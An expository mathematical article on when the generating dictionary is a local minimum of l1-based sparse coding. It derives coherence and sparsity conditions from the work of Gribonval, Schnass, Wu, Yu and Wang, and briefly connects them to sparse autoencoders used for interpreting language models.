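# When the true dictionary is a local minimum of l1-based sparse coding

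## What does it mean to identify a dictionary locally?

Sparse coding, or dictionary learning, is a family of methods that represent each data vector as a combination of a few elements from a larger set, and learn both the set and the combinations. The elements are unit-length vectors called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Engineers had long designed dictionaries by hand, such as wavelets, for kinds of signal they already understood. Around 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field instead learned one from patches of natural photographs. According to the survey *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), the learned atoms were small oriented stripe patterns, similar to those that drive cells at the first stage of the visual cortex. Dictionary learning is now commonly used for denoising, compression and separating mixed signals.

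For denoising or compression, it hardly matters which dictionary the algorithm finds. As Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) observe in *Sparse and spurious*, two dictionaries that remove noise equally well are equally good. The choice matters a great deal when someone interprets the atoms. In source localization, an atom represents the direction a signal arrived from, and in topic modelling it represents a topic. If the data came from a particular set of atoms, we want to know that the algorithm finds that set and no other. Much of the theory addresses only whether an algorithm already at the true dictionary, or very near it, will stay there.

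### The model and the objectives

Let each data vector x have d entries, and let the dictionary D be a matrix with d rows and K columns, one column per atom. The theory assumes that a reference dictionary D* generated the data:

x = D* α

Here α is a vector of K coefficients, most of them zero. An observer sees N samples x₁, …, x_N but not D* or the coefficients. The noisy version adds a small error vector ε to the right-hand side.

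To recover D* one needs a score for candidate dictionaries. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, begin with the obvious one, the number of nonzero coefficients a dictionary needs to reproduce the data. Finding that number is NP-hard even for a single signal and a known dictionary, and the score is unstable under noise. So they replace the count by the l1 norm ‖α‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and arrive at the l1 criterion:

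C(D) = Σᵢ min ‖αᵢ‖₁ over all αᵢ with D αᵢ = xᵢ

When the dictionary is known, minimizing the l1 norm gives the sparsest solution, as long as that solution is sparse enough.

As it stands, though, the criterion has a loophole. Multiply every atom by ten and divide every coefficient by ten: the product D α has not changed and the l1 norm has dropped to a tenth. Atoms could grow and coefficients shrink for ever, at no cost and with nothing learned about the data. Hence the constraint that every atom has length one. (Allowing lengths up to one leads to the same optimum, because the atoms grow until they reach the limit.)

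Real data contain noise, and then exact reproduction is the wrong demand. The Lasso objective relaxes it:

min over α of ½‖x − D α‖² + λ‖α‖₁

averaged over the samples. The penalty weight λ sets how much reconstruction error one accepts in exchange for smaller coefficients. This is the form that practitioners mostly run; in 2014 Gribonval and his co-authors knew of no efficient heuristic for the version with exact constraints, while free software for the Lasso version was in wide use. The relaxation has a price. Even at D = D* the penalty pulls every nonzero coefficient towards zero, the reconstruction falls a little short, and a slight shift of the atoms may lower the total. Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012), in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*, therefore look for a local minimum in a neighbourhood of D* and do not expect one exactly there.

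Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers train on the internal activations of language models, perform an approximate form of sparse coding, typically with many more atoms than dimensions. An SAE is a one-layer network whose encoder f turns an activation vector x into a sparse code α = f(x), usually with no negative entries, and whose decoder reconstructs x as D α. With an l1 penalty on the code, the training loss is the Lasso objective, except that the encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass, whereas sparse coding solves a separate minimization for every x. The decoder's columns are the atoms, and people interpret them as concepts that the language model uses. That interpretation is safe only if the minima of the loss lie at the features that generated the activations, if such features exist. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) partially supports this, showing that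 under a condition on the angles between the features, the true ones are an optimal solution in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has more than one active feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies the related problem of when two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree on atoms and codes. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a paper on SAEs that learn incorrect features, cites the older theorems on l1 dictionary learning.

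### Non-convexity and the copies of every minimum

The Lasso objective is convex in the coefficients α when the dictionary D is fixed, and convex in D when α is fixed, but it is not convex in both together because it depends on the product Dα. For example, in one dimension with one atom and a single data point x = 1, both D = 1, α = 1 and D = −1, α = −1 reconstruct the point exactly. If the reconstruction error were jointly convex, the midpoint of these two solutions would also be a perfect fit, but the midpoint is D = 0, α = 0, which reconstructs 0 instead of 1. The unit-length constraint on atoms is a second source of non-convexity, since the average of two unit vectors is generally shorter than one. So the l1 norm makes the search for sparse coefficients convex when the dictionary is known, but the problem is still non-convex when the dictionary is unknown.

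The one-atom case also shows a symmetry that no amount of data removes. Flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficients leaves every product unchanged, and so does reordering the atoms and their coefficients to match. There are K! orders and 2^K choices of sign, so every minimum comes in 2^K·K! copies, which is 8 for two atoms and about 3.7 billion for ten. Identifying D* can therefore only mean identifying it up to the order and signs of its atoms.

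The copies don't complicate the study of a single minimum, because they are isolated from one another. They do interfere with convex relaxation, the usual way to make a hard problem tractable. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) explain why in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*. A convex relaxation must admit every average of admissible solutions, including averages of the copies, and by convexity its objective is no larger at such an average than at the copies. But the average of D and −D is the zero matrix, which carries no information about the atoms.

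### Local minimum, global minimum, only minimum

A function with this many minima leaves room for three separate questions about D*:

- Is D* a local minimum, so that no dictionary sufficiently close to it has a lower cost?
- Is it a global minimum, with no lower cost anywhere?
- Is it the only local minimum, apart from its own copies?

Local identifiability means that the answer to the first question is yes. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in l1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) lists two meanings of global identifiability, which correspond to the second question and, more strictly, the third. Practitioners would most like the answer to the third to be yes, because any algorithm that reaches a local minimum would then recover D* from any starting point. Gribonval and Schnass call this their ultimate goal and work on the first question as a necessary step towards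 it.

Most algorithms alternate between improving the coefficients with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the coefficients fixed, so the cost never rises. If D* is a strict local minimum, with a lower cost than everything immediately around it, a descent method that starts close enough and takes small steps settles at D*. How close the start must be depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues distinguish the region in which D* has the lowest cost from the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a given algorithm reaches D*. For an algorithm that lowers the cost at every step, the basin lies inside the region, but it may be much smaller because the region can contain other local minima where the algorithm gets stuck.

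Local identifiability does not guarantee that an algorithm will recover D* from a random start, but people use random starts. They start from a random matrix or use randomly picked data points as atoms, run the algorithm several times and keep the dictionary with the lowest objective value. This procedure relies on D* being the global minimum, which it sometimes is not.

Some evidence suggests that random starts work better than one might expect. Sun and colleagues cut each greyscale photograph into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and learned an orthogonal dictionary for it from 100 random starting points. The final l1 costs for a given photograph differed by less than one part in a thousand. Even equal costs would not prove that the dictionaries were the same, and nobody knows a photograph's true dictionary to check them against. The experiment also covers only orthogonal atoms.

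Showing that D* is not a local minimum is more conclusive than showing that it is. If D* is not a local minimum, descent moves away from it even when it starts there, and more computing power does not help. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) states that if D* is not identifiable, no algorithm can both solve the l1 problem and return D*. For the same reason, the paper's numerical check starts an alternating minimization at D* and measures how far the result is from D*.

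### Assumptions about the atoms and the coefficients

Whether D* is a local minimum depends on the geometry of its atoms and the statistics of the coefficients. The first distinction in the geometry is between complete and overcomplete dictionaries. A complete dictionary is a basis, so it has as many atoms as dimensions (K = d) and is invertible. (Gribonval and Schnass use "complete" more loosely, for any dictionary whose atoms span the space.) If D is complete, only the coefficient vector D⁻¹x reproduces x, so the inner minimization in the l1 criterion disappears and the cost is the sum of ‖D⁻¹xᵢ‖₁. An overcomplete dictionary has K greater than d. Infinitely many coefficient vectors reproduce the same x, and the inner minimization selects among them, which makes the analysis considerably harder. With SAEs, K is also unknown. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has an identifiability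 theorem for that case, which concerns the smallest set of features that accounts for the data.

Coherence measures how alike the atoms are. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms,

μ = max |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| over i ≠ j

and runs from 0 for orthogonal atoms to 1 when two atoms lie on the same line. A coherence of 0.05 in the plane means an angle of about 87 degrees, and 0.7 means about 46. Intuitively, the more alike two atoms are, the more easily one of them can stand in for the other, and the less a wrong dictionary costs.

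Two random models of the coefficients are common in the literature. In the s-sparse Gaussian model, exactly s of the K coefficients, chosen at random, are nonzero, with values drawn from a standard Gaussian. Every data point then lies in the span of s atoms. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, each coefficient is independently nonzero with probability p, and Gaussian when nonzero. The average number of nonzeros is pK, but a sample can have any number from none to all K, so some points are not sparse. Wu and Yu draw 1,000 points from each model for two atoms with inner product 0.7. In the s-sparse model with s = 1, every point falls on one of two lines. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model with p = 0.2, most of the nonzero points still do, but about 4 in 100 samples have both coefficients active and scatter across the plane.

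These models are convenient but not meant to describe real data, and Wang and colleagues say the models are very unlikely to fit any. In particular, both assume that the signs of the coefficients are independent and that no pair of atoms is especially likely to occur together.

The finite-sample objective is the average cost over N samples, while the population objective is the expected cost under the model, as if N were infinite. Proofs usually start with the population objective, which does not depend on the particular samples drawn, and then establish how large N must be for the same conclusion to hold for the finite-sample objective with high probability.

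### Two atoms in the plane

When d = K = 2, the whole landscape fits into one picture, which Gribonval and Schnass draw. They take two atoms with coherence 0.05 and generate 1,000 points from the Bernoulli-Gaussian model with p = 0.7, so the coefficients are not very sparse. About 420 points should lie exactly on the two lines through the atoms, 490 off them and 90 at the origin, where both coefficients are zero.

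Two angles between 0 and π describe any candidate dictionary, and this range excludes sign flips. The l1 cost C(D) can then be plotted as a surface over the pairs of angles. The cost goes to infinity near the diagonal, where the two candidate atoms almost coincide, because nearly parallel atoms need very large coefficients to reach points away from their common line. The plot therefore shows −1/C(D), which has its minima in the same places. The surface has exactly two minima, one at the true pair of angles and one at the same pair in swapped order, even though about half of the data points are not sparse.

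An example with orthogonal atoms along the two axes shows why those points do so little damage. If the first atom turns by 0.1 radians towards the second and the second stays fixed, the l1 norm of the coefficients for the point (1, 0), which lies on the first atom, rises from 1 to about 1.105. It would rise by the same amount if the atom turned the other way. For the point (1, 1), the norm falls from 2 to about 1.905 because the atom has moved towards it, but for the mirror image (1, −1) it rises from 2 to about 2.105. With random signs, points of these two kinds are equally common and their changes nearly cancel. The remaining increase comes from the points on the turned atom's original line, and it grows in proportion to the angle whichever way the atom turns.

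The cost has a kink at the true dictionary because some coefficients are exactly zero, so Gribonval and Schnass chose a coefficient model that produces exact zeros. A Laplace distribution would be the natural statistical match for the l1 norm, but it produces no exact zeros. The minimum might then lie close to D* but never exactly on it, however many samples one drew.

They also repeated the two-atom experiment for other values of p and μ, with a hundred random draws each. For small p, errors stayed rare even when the atoms were highly coherent. For larger p, errors stayed rare only when the atoms were close enough to orthogonal.

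## When is a basis a local minimum of the l1 norm?

From their two-atom simulations, Gribonval and Schnass inferred a rule of thumb that errors are rare when μ < 1 − p, given enough samples and a small p. We can explain this threshold by calculating whether the total l1 norm of the coefficients rises or falls when the dictionary moves slightly away from D*. The calculation is short and fairly simple for a basis, because each signal x has only one set of coefficients, D⁻¹x, in a given dictionary D.

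The cost has a kink at D*, so the usual method of setting a gradient to zero doesn't work. Gribonval and Schnass instead use one-sided derivatives, which measure how fast the cost changes as the dictionary moves away from D* in a given direction.

### Turning one of two atoms

Take two atoms d₁ and d₂ with inner product μ, and assume μ ≥ 0 (otherwise flip the sign of one atom). Mix a small amount t of d₂ into d₁, where t may be positive or negative. The sum d₁ + t d₂ has length of about 1 + tμ, so d₁'s own share must shrink to keep the length at one:

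d₁(t) = (1 − tμ) d₁ + t d₂

This holds up to terms of order t². A sample x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ is still the same point in space, but the coefficients that reproduce it have changed:

α₁ becomes (1 + tμ) α₁, and α₂ becomes α₂ − t α₁

The coefficient α₁ grows because the new atom contains less of d₁. The coefficient α₂ changes because the new atom already supplies some of d₂. The l1 norm of the sample changes accordingly:

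- |α₁| changes by tμ|α₁|, a cost if d₁ turns towards d₂ (t > 0) and a saving if it turns away.
- If α₂ is nonzero, |α₂| changes by −t α₁ sign(α₂), which can be a cost or a saving depending on the signs.
- If α₂ is zero, |α₂| rises from 0 to |t||α₁|, whatever the sign of t.

Averaged over the distribution of the coefficients, the change in cost per sample is

t · (μ E|α₁| − E[α₁ sign α₂]) + |t| · E[|α₁| where α₂ = 0]

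where the last expectation counts |α₁| only in samples with α₂ = 0 and counts 0 in all others. The part multiplied by t switches sign when t does. Unless it happens to be exactly zero, one of the two directions therefore saves cost. The part multiplied by |t| is a cost both ways, and it comes entirely from the coefficients at zero. D* is a local minimum if that cost outweighs the best available saving. Turning d₂ instead gives the same expression with the roles swapped, and if both atoms turn at once the first-order changes add up. So the condition, for j = 1, k = 2 and again for j = 2, k = 1, is

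|E[α_j sign α_k] − μ E|α_j|| < E[|α_j| where α_k = 0]

If the left side is larger for either pair, D* is not a local minimum. If the two sides are equal, the first-order terms cancel in one direction, and higher-order terms determine whether D* is a local minimum.

### What the condition gives for particular coefficients

In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model the signs are random and independent, so E[α_j sign α_k] = 0. The mean size of a coefficient is E|α_j| = p√(2/π). Since atom k is off with probability 1 − p regardless of atom j, the right-hand side is p(1 − p)√(2/π). The common factor cancels and leaves

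μ < 1 − p

which is the simulated rule. Wu and Yu obtain the same boundary from their general theorem and note that it agrees well with the simulation.

Take μ = 0.5. With p = 0.3 the condition is 0.5 < 0.7, so D* is a local minimum. With p = 0.6 it is 0.5 < 0.4, which is false. Turning d₁ away from d₂ by a small amount t then lowers the l1 norm of d₁'s own coefficients by about 0.239t and raises that of the coefficients that were zero by about 0.191t. The total l1 norm falls, so a descent algorithm that starts at D* moves the atoms apart. In general, when coefficients have random signs, the l1 norm is lower for atoms that are closer to orthogonal, and only the zeros keep similar atoms from moving apart.

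The factor √(2/π), the only part that came from the Gaussian, cancelled. So for two atoms whose coefficients are nonzero independently, each with probability p, any symmetric distribution of the nonzero values gives the same line μ = 1 − p, which depends only on how often a coefficient is zero.

In the 1-sparse model, the coefficient of atom k is zero whenever that of atom j is nonzero. The right-hand side therefore equals E|α_j|, and the condition reduces to μ < 1, which any two distinct atoms satisfy, however similar they are. Both data sets that Wu and Yu drew with inner product 0.7 meet the condition, the 1-sparse one because 0.7 < 1 and the Bernoulli-Gaussian one with p = 0.2 because 0.7 < 0.8.

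Non-negative coefficients bring the term E[α_j sign α_k] into play. Suppose the atoms again switch on independently with probability p but their coefficients are never negative. Then sign α_k is 1 whenever atom k is on, so E[α_j sign α_k] = p E|α_j|, and the condition becomes

|p − μ| < 1 − p

with μ now the signed inner product, since flipping an atom would make its coefficients negative. At p = 0.6 this requires μ between 0.2 and 1. The atoms with μ = 0.5 that failed with random signs now pass, and orthogonal atoms fail. The reason is that samples with both atoms active all lie in the wedge between the atoms, and when an atom turns into that wedge it gets closer to all of them. With random signs, as many samples lie on the other side and the effect cancels.

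### Any number of atoms

With K atoms, the dictionary can move by mixing several atoms into several others at once. If we mix an amount t z_j of one atom k into each other atom j, where the z_j form a vector z with K − 1 entries, then α_k changes by −t Σ z_j α_j in each sample. Each α_j also grows by the fraction t z_j⟨d_j, d_k⟩, because atom j must keep its unit length. To first order, the changes in the l1 norm from mixing in different atoms add up, so Gribonval and Schnass can test one k at a time.

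Let A be the K × N matrix whose columns are the coefficient vectors of the N samples. For a given k, separate the samples in which atom k is on from those in which it is off, and drop row k. The result is two matrices with K − 1 rows: A_k for the "on" samples and Ā_k for the "off" samples. (Gribonval and Schnass call them X_k and X̄_k.) Let s_k be the list of signs of α_k in the "on" samples. The vector u_k then has one entry for every other atom j:

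u_k[j] = Σ α_j sign(α_k) − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩ Σ |α_j|

with both sums running over the samples. In matrix form the first sum is A_k s_k. Divided by N, u_k[j] is the sample version of the quantity inside the absolute value in the two-atom condition. The first-order change in the l1 norm is

−t ⟨u_k, z⟩ + |t| · ‖Ā_kᵀ z‖₁

The second term adds up |Σ z_j α_j| over the samples where atom k is off. For D* to be a local minimum, this term must be at least as large as the first for every k and every z. That is the necessary condition in *Dictionary Identification*:

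max over k of sup over z ≠ 0 of |⟨u_k, z⟩| / ‖Ā_kᵀ z‖₁ ≤ 1

If the dictionary is a basis and the left side is strictly below 1, D* is a strict local minimum. The slope is then positive in every direction away from D*, and because the directions form a closed and bounded set, the smallest slope is also positive. Close enough to D*, the higher-order terms are too small to cancel this slope.

The necessary condition also holds for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, provided A has the smallest l1 norm of all coefficients that reproduce the data with the given dictionary. The proof of sufficiency does not extend to these dictionaries, because the coefficients can change even when the dictionary stays fixed.

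A basis can fail to be a local minimum even if every pair of its atoms passes the test on its own. Suppose three atoms have the same inner product μ with one another and Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients with p = 0.5. Each pair passes if μ < 0.5. When atom 1 is mixed equally into atoms 2 and 3, so that z = (1, 1), the decreases in the l1 norm from the two atoms add up, but the increases partly cancel. This happens in samples where α₁ is zero and the other two coefficients are active, because the new α₁ is proportional to α₂ + α₃, whose terms partly cancel when their signs differ. The mean of |α₂ + α₃| over these samples is only √2 times that of a single active coefficient, so the requirement tightens to μ < 0.427. Since atoms 2 and 3 are interchangeable, no other z gives a stricter requirement. Wu and Yu give a sharper analysis of how this boundary moves with K and the sparsity.

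Wang and colleagues state the condition for the population objective, with expectations in place of the sums, and for a much wider class of coefficients, including non-negative ones. They show that D* is a sharp local minimum, meaning that the objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from D*, if and only if the supremum is below 1. If the supremum is above 1, D* is not a local minimum.

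### The hypercube

The supremum over z is awkward to picture, but it has an equivalent geometric form. Each sample in which atom k is off supplies a vector a_i, its K − 1 coefficients on the other atoms. Give each of these M samples a weight w_i between −1 and 1 and add up the weighted vectors:

Σ w_i a_i = Ā_k w

The possible weight lists w form a hypercube in M dimensions. Ā_k maps this hypercube to the set of possible sums, which is a polytope (the higher-dimensional analogue of a polygon) in K − 1 dimensions. The necessary condition holds exactly when u_k lies in this polytope for every k, and the sufficient condition holds exactly when, for every k, some weights strictly between −1 and 1 produce u_k.

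For one direction of the proof, if u_k = Ā_k w, then ⟨u_k, z⟩ = Σ w_i ⟨a_i, z⟩ ≤ (max |w_i|) Σ |⟨a_i, z⟩| = (max |w_i|) ‖Ā_kᵀ z‖₁. The other direction follows from linear programming duality.

At a nonzero coefficient, the slope of |α_k| is either 1 or −1. At zero, the graph of the absolute value has a corner, and a line through the corner with any slope from −1 to 1 stays on or below the graph. The weights w_i are, up to sign, slopes chosen at these corners. D* passes the test if some choice of weights makes all the first-order changes cancel. The more samples don't use atom k, the more freedom there is to choose the weights.

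For an orthonormal dictionary, all the inner products vanish and u_k reduces to v_k = A_k s_k, the sum of the other atoms' coefficients over the samples where α_k is positive, minus the same sum where it is negative. *Dictionary Identifiability from Few Training Samples* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2008) treats this case separately. If strict weights exist for every k, D* is a strict local minimum among all bases of unit vectors, including those that are not orthogonal. The condition involves only the coefficients, so if A satisfies it for one orthonormal dictionary, A satisfies it for all of them.

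With K = 3 the polytopes are polygons in the plane, and Gribonval and Schnass plot two of them for orthonormal atoms. The vector v_k lies well inside its polygon when p = 0.5 and N = 20, but outside it when p = 0.9 and N = 100, even though the second data set has five times as many samples. In both cases about 10 samples should have atom k off, so each polygon is built from about 10 vectors. But v_k is a sum over about 10 samples in the sparser data set and about 90 in the denser one, and a sum of random terms grows with the number of terms.

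More data would fix the second case. The terms in v_k have random signs, so its length grows like √N, while the polygon grows in proportion to N. If the atoms are orthonormal and p < 1, v_k eventually ends up inside the polygon. If they are not orthonormal, u_k contains the extra term ⟨d_j, d_k⟩ Σ |α_j|, which also grows in proportion to N, so coherence sets a limit that more data cannot remove.

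### Separating the data from the dictionary

The vector u_k mixes the coefficients with the inner products of the atoms. To say which dictionaries a given data set can identify, Gribonval and Schnass pull the two apart. They measure vectors by an l_q norm, where q can be any number from 1 to infinity. The case q = 2 is ordinary length and q = ∞ is the largest absolute entry. Three quantities then describe the coefficients:

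- r_q, the radius of the largest l_q ball that fits inside all K polytopes;
- b_q, the largest l_q norm among the vectors v_k;
- g, the largest l1 norm of any row of A, that is, the total activity of the most active atom.

A single number describes the dictionary. Let m_k be the list of inner products of atom k with all the other atoms, and let μ_q be the largest l_q norm among the m_k. Their Theorem 4.1 states that D*, if it is a basis, is a strict local minimum whenever

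μ_q < (r_q − b_q) / g

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The l_q norm of u_k is at most that of v_k plus g times that of m_k, and hence at most b_q + g μ_q. If this bound is below r_q, then u_k lies inside the ball and so inside the polytope. Once the coefficients are known, the theorem covers every basis with small enough μ_q. However, the ball only crudely approximates the polytope.

The quantity μ_∞ is the coherence μ. The quantity μ_2 is the largest root-sum-of-squares of one atom's inner products, and it can be large when μ is tiny. Suppose half of the K atoms come from one orthonormal basis and half from another, chosen so that every inner product between the two halves is 1/√K in size. As K grows, the coherence goes to zero. Each atom still has K/2 inner products of that size, and μ_2 stays at √(1/2), about 0.71. (Gribonval and Schnass use this kind of dictionary as an example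 and give 0.5 for the case of equal halves, which is the sum of squares without the root.)

The best q depends on the shape of the polytopes. For K = 3, N = 2,000 and p = 0.1, the plotted polygon is close to a square. Most of the samples that build it have at most one other atom active, so their vectors lie along the axes, and weighted sums of such vectors fill a square. For p = 0.9, most vectors are oblique to the axes and the polygon is close to a disc. On average, both shapes extend about 144 units along the axes, because p(1 − p) is the same for both, but the square extends further towards its corners. If the polytope is a cube, q = ∞ is best and the condition involves only the coherence. If it is a ball, q = 2 is at least as good as any smaller q, and whether a larger q does better depends on b_q.

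### How many samples are enough?

For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, Gribonval and Schnass estimate the three quantities with q = 2. When N is large they are close to

r_2 ≈ N p(1 − p)√(2/π),  b_2 ≈ p√(NK),  g ≈ N p√(2/π)

Dividing gives the condition in Theorem 5.1, their main result:

μ_2 < 1 − p − √(πK / 2N)

The subtracted term arises because the sample is finite, and it vanishes as N grows. The right-hand side is positive only if N exceeds πK / (2(1 − p)²). For K = 3 that is about 19 samples at p = 0.5 and about 470 at p = 0.9, which is consistent with the two polygons with 20 and 100 samples. The theorem assumes p < 4/5 only to keep the probability bound simple.

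D* is then a local minimum except with probability at most

4K · exp( (K/2) log(9K / ε²p) − N p(1 − p) ε²(1 − 2ε)/2 )

where ε is a number below 1/5 that is larger the more slack there is between μ_2 and 1 − p. The bound goes to zero quickly once N exceeds a constant times K log K / (p(1 − p)ε²). So for fixed sparsity the number of samples needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of atoms. Earlier identifiability results for dictionaries had seemed to need a number that grows exponentially in K, and they did not tolerate samples with many active atoms. At least K + 1 samples are necessary in any case, since with fewer the atoms could simply be rescaled copies of the data points.

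The constants make the bound much weaker than its growth rate suggests. For K = 100, p = 0.3 and a nearly orthogonal dictionary with μ_2 = 0.1, the condition on μ_2 holds at about 440 samples. But the largest admissible ε is about 0.07, and the failure bound drops below one only at about 1.6 million samples, or 16,000 per atom. Gribonval and Schnass describe typical applications as having not much more than 1,000 samples per dimension. The bound comes from a worst-case argument over all directions z, so real data sets may well need far fewer samples.

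Using μ_2 also makes the theorem stricter than necessary. In the example of three atoms with p = 0.5 and a common inner product, μ_2 = √2 μ, so the theorem covers μ < 0.354, while the true limit is 0.427. Gribonval and Schnass suspected that q = ∞ was the more appropriate choice, which would have given a condition on the coherence alone, μ < 1 − p. In this example that condition would allow μ up to 0.5, which is above the true limit. The gap between μ_2 and the true requirement becomes wide when the coefficients are sparse and there are many atoms.

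### Why the zeros must be exact

Every version of the condition compares a possible decrease in the l1 norm with an increase that only exactly zero coefficients produce. If atom k's coefficient is never zero, Ā_k has no columns, its polytope is the single point 0, and D* can satisfy the condition only if u_k is exactly zero. For Gaussian coefficients with p = 1 and orthonormal atoms, the data distribution is rotationally symmetric, so nothing in the data distinguishes D* from other orthonormal dictionaries, which all give the same expected l1 norm.

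For the same reason, the minimum cannot be exactly at D* when the coefficients are Laplace, since these are practically never exactly zero. In a finite sample u_k is practically never zero either, so turning the atoms slightly in some direction lowers the cost.

For orthogonal atoms, this displacement can shrink as N grows, because the average of α_j sign(α_k) tends to zero. For two atoms with μ > 0, it persists even with infinite data. The slope at D* is then μ E|α_j| per sample, and no opposing term offsets it.

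The l1 norm is the negative log density of Laplace coefficients, up to a constant, but the likelihood of a basis also depends on its determinant. For N samples whose Laplace coefficients have mean size 1, the negative log-likelihood is the total l1 norm plus N log |det D|, up to a constant. Turning d₁ towards d₂ by t raises the expected l1 norm by Ntμ and lowers the determinant term by the same amount. The full likelihood therefore has zero slope at D*, while the l1 norm alone decreases as the atoms become more orthogonal.

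Small perturbations of the zero coefficients cause the same difficulty. If the data are x = D*α + ε, the coefficients that reproduce x exactly with D* are α + D*⁻¹ε, and the noise makes almost all of them nonzero, even where α is zero. Requiring exact reproduction therefore removes the term that made D* a local minimum. Gribonval and colleagues point out that the structure of the 2009 proof depends on the absence of noise and does not extend to noisy data in a straightforward way.

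## How sparse must the coefficients be, exactly?

The rule μ_2 < 1 − p excludes many dictionaries that are local minima, because its proof replaces each polytope with a ball inside it. In 2015 Wu and Yu avoided the ball by working from the population objective, which has a closed formula for every basis when the coefficients are Gaussian, and found exactly where D* stops being a local minimum.

### The boundary for Gaussian coefficients

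We again mix an amount t z_j of atom k into each other atom j, and write m_k for the vector of inner products of atom k with the other atoms. When the coefficients have random signs, the mixing has two effects on the expected l1 norm. One can lower it by at most |t| · |⟨m_k, z⟩| · E|α_j|, and the other raises it by |t| times the mean of |Σ z_j α_j|, counting only samples where α_k = 0.

In the s-sparse Gaussian model we can compute that mean. Once we know which s atoms are active, Σ z_j α_j is a Gaussian variable whose standard deviation is the length of z restricted to those atoms, and its mean absolute value is √(2/π) times that length. Averaging over all sets S of s atoms that leave out k gives, up to a constant, the norm

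‖z‖_(s) = Σ_S ‖z_S‖₂ / C(K − 2, s − 1)

where C(K − 2, s − 1) is the number of such sets that contain any one given atom. After cancelling common factors, D* is a local minimum if for every k and every nonzero z

|⟨m_k, z⟩| < (K − s)/(K − 1) · ‖z‖_(s)

The largest value of ⟨m_k, z⟩ over all z with ‖z‖_(s) = 1 is the dual norm of m_k, written ‖m_k‖*_(s). So the condition is that ‖m_k‖*_(s) < (K − s)/(K − 1) for every k. If ‖m_k‖*_(s) > (K − s)/(K − 1) for some k, D* is not a local minimum. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, the norm also averages over the number of active atoms, and the right-hand side is 1 − p. In both models, the right-hand side is the probability that atom k is off when another given atom is on.

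The dual norm depends on s. At s = 1 it is the largest entry of m_k, so the condition involves only the coherence. At s = K − 1 it is the Euclidean length of m_k, on which μ_2 is based. Gribonval and Schnass therefore used the measure that suits the densest coefficients. They guessed that the coherence would be a better measure, but that is true only at s = 1. Values of s between these extremes need a norm that changes with s.

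### Other coefficients, and sharpness

The wider class of coefficients that Wang and colleagues treat allows any joint distribution of the nonzero values with a density and a finite mean, so the values may also be correlated. They collect the first-order savings in a K × K matrix B with entries

B_kj = E[α_j sign(α_k)] − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩ E|α_j|

The first term measures how the coefficients of atoms j and k vary together, and the second measures how much the atoms overlap. The diagonal of B is zero. For a matrix A whose entry A_kj is the amount of atom k mixed into atom j, the first-order cost is

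‖A‖_α = Σ_k E[ |Σ_j A_kj α_j| where α_k = 0 ]

This is a semi-norm, because it is zero for any diagonal matrix, whatever the diagonal entries. Its dual norm ‖B‖*_α is the largest ratio of Σ A_kj B_kj to ‖A‖_α over all nonzero A with a zero diagonal. In this notation their condition for a sharp local minimum, Theorem 4, reads

‖B‖*_α < 1

and D* is not a local minimum if ‖B‖*_α > 1.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on how steeply the objective rises. Per unit of distance from D*, the rise is at least

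c_α (1 − ‖B‖*_α) / (√2 ‖D*‖₂²)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in D's entries. ‖D*‖₂ is the largest factor by which D* stretches a vector, and c_α is a constant that depends on the coefficients. For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, c_α is at least p(1 − p)√(2/π), and this bound goes to zero when atoms are almost never or almost always on.

When ‖B‖*_α = 1, the theorem doesn't determine whether D* is a local minimum. Its proof shows only that D* is not a sharp minimum, because in some direction the first-order increase and decrease in the objective cancel, leaving the second-order terms to decide. For two atoms with Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients and μ = 1 − p, these terms are positive, so D* is still a strict local minimum, but the objective rises only with the square of the distance from D*. With μ = p = 0.5, turning one atom away from the other by about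 0.1 radians raises the expected l1 norm by only about 0.3 percent. A finite sample would almost never give exact equality, and chance would determine whether the value fell above or below 1.

### Atoms that all overlap equally

The dual norm usually has no closed formula, but it does when every pair of atoms has the same inner product μ > 0. Since all the other atoms are interchangeable, the strictest direction is to mix atom k into all of them equally. The saving is then proportional to μ(K − 1) · s/K. The cost comes from the (K − s)/K of samples in which atom k is off, and in these the sum of s independent Gaussian coefficients has typical size √s. Comparing the two, D* is a sharp local minimum exactly when

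μ√s < (K − s)/(K − 1)

With K = 10 and s = 4, the right-hand side is 0.667 and √s is 2, so μ must be below 0.33. With K = 100 and s = 9, μ must be below 0.31.

The square root comes from cancellation. If the s active coefficients had the same sign, their sum would be about s times as large as one of them. With random signs it is only about √s times as large, so the increase in the l1 norm from mixing atoms grows more slowly with s than the decrease does. For symmetric distributions of the nonzero values other than the Gaussian, the factor 1/√s becomes E|α_1 + … + α_s| / (s E|α_1|), with all s coefficients active. For two active Laplace coefficients this is 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Gaussian ones. Wang and colleagues plot the boundary for K = 10 and K = 20, and the Laplace curve is slightly higher. By the central limit theorem, the factor still shrinks like 1/√s for any symmetric distribution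 with finite variance.

The effect of K depends on whether we fix s or the fraction of atoms that are active. With s = 4, going from 10 atoms to 100 raises the limit on μ from 0.33 to 0.48, because each atom is inactive more often. If 40 percent of the atoms are active in both cases, the limit falls from 0.33 to 0.096.

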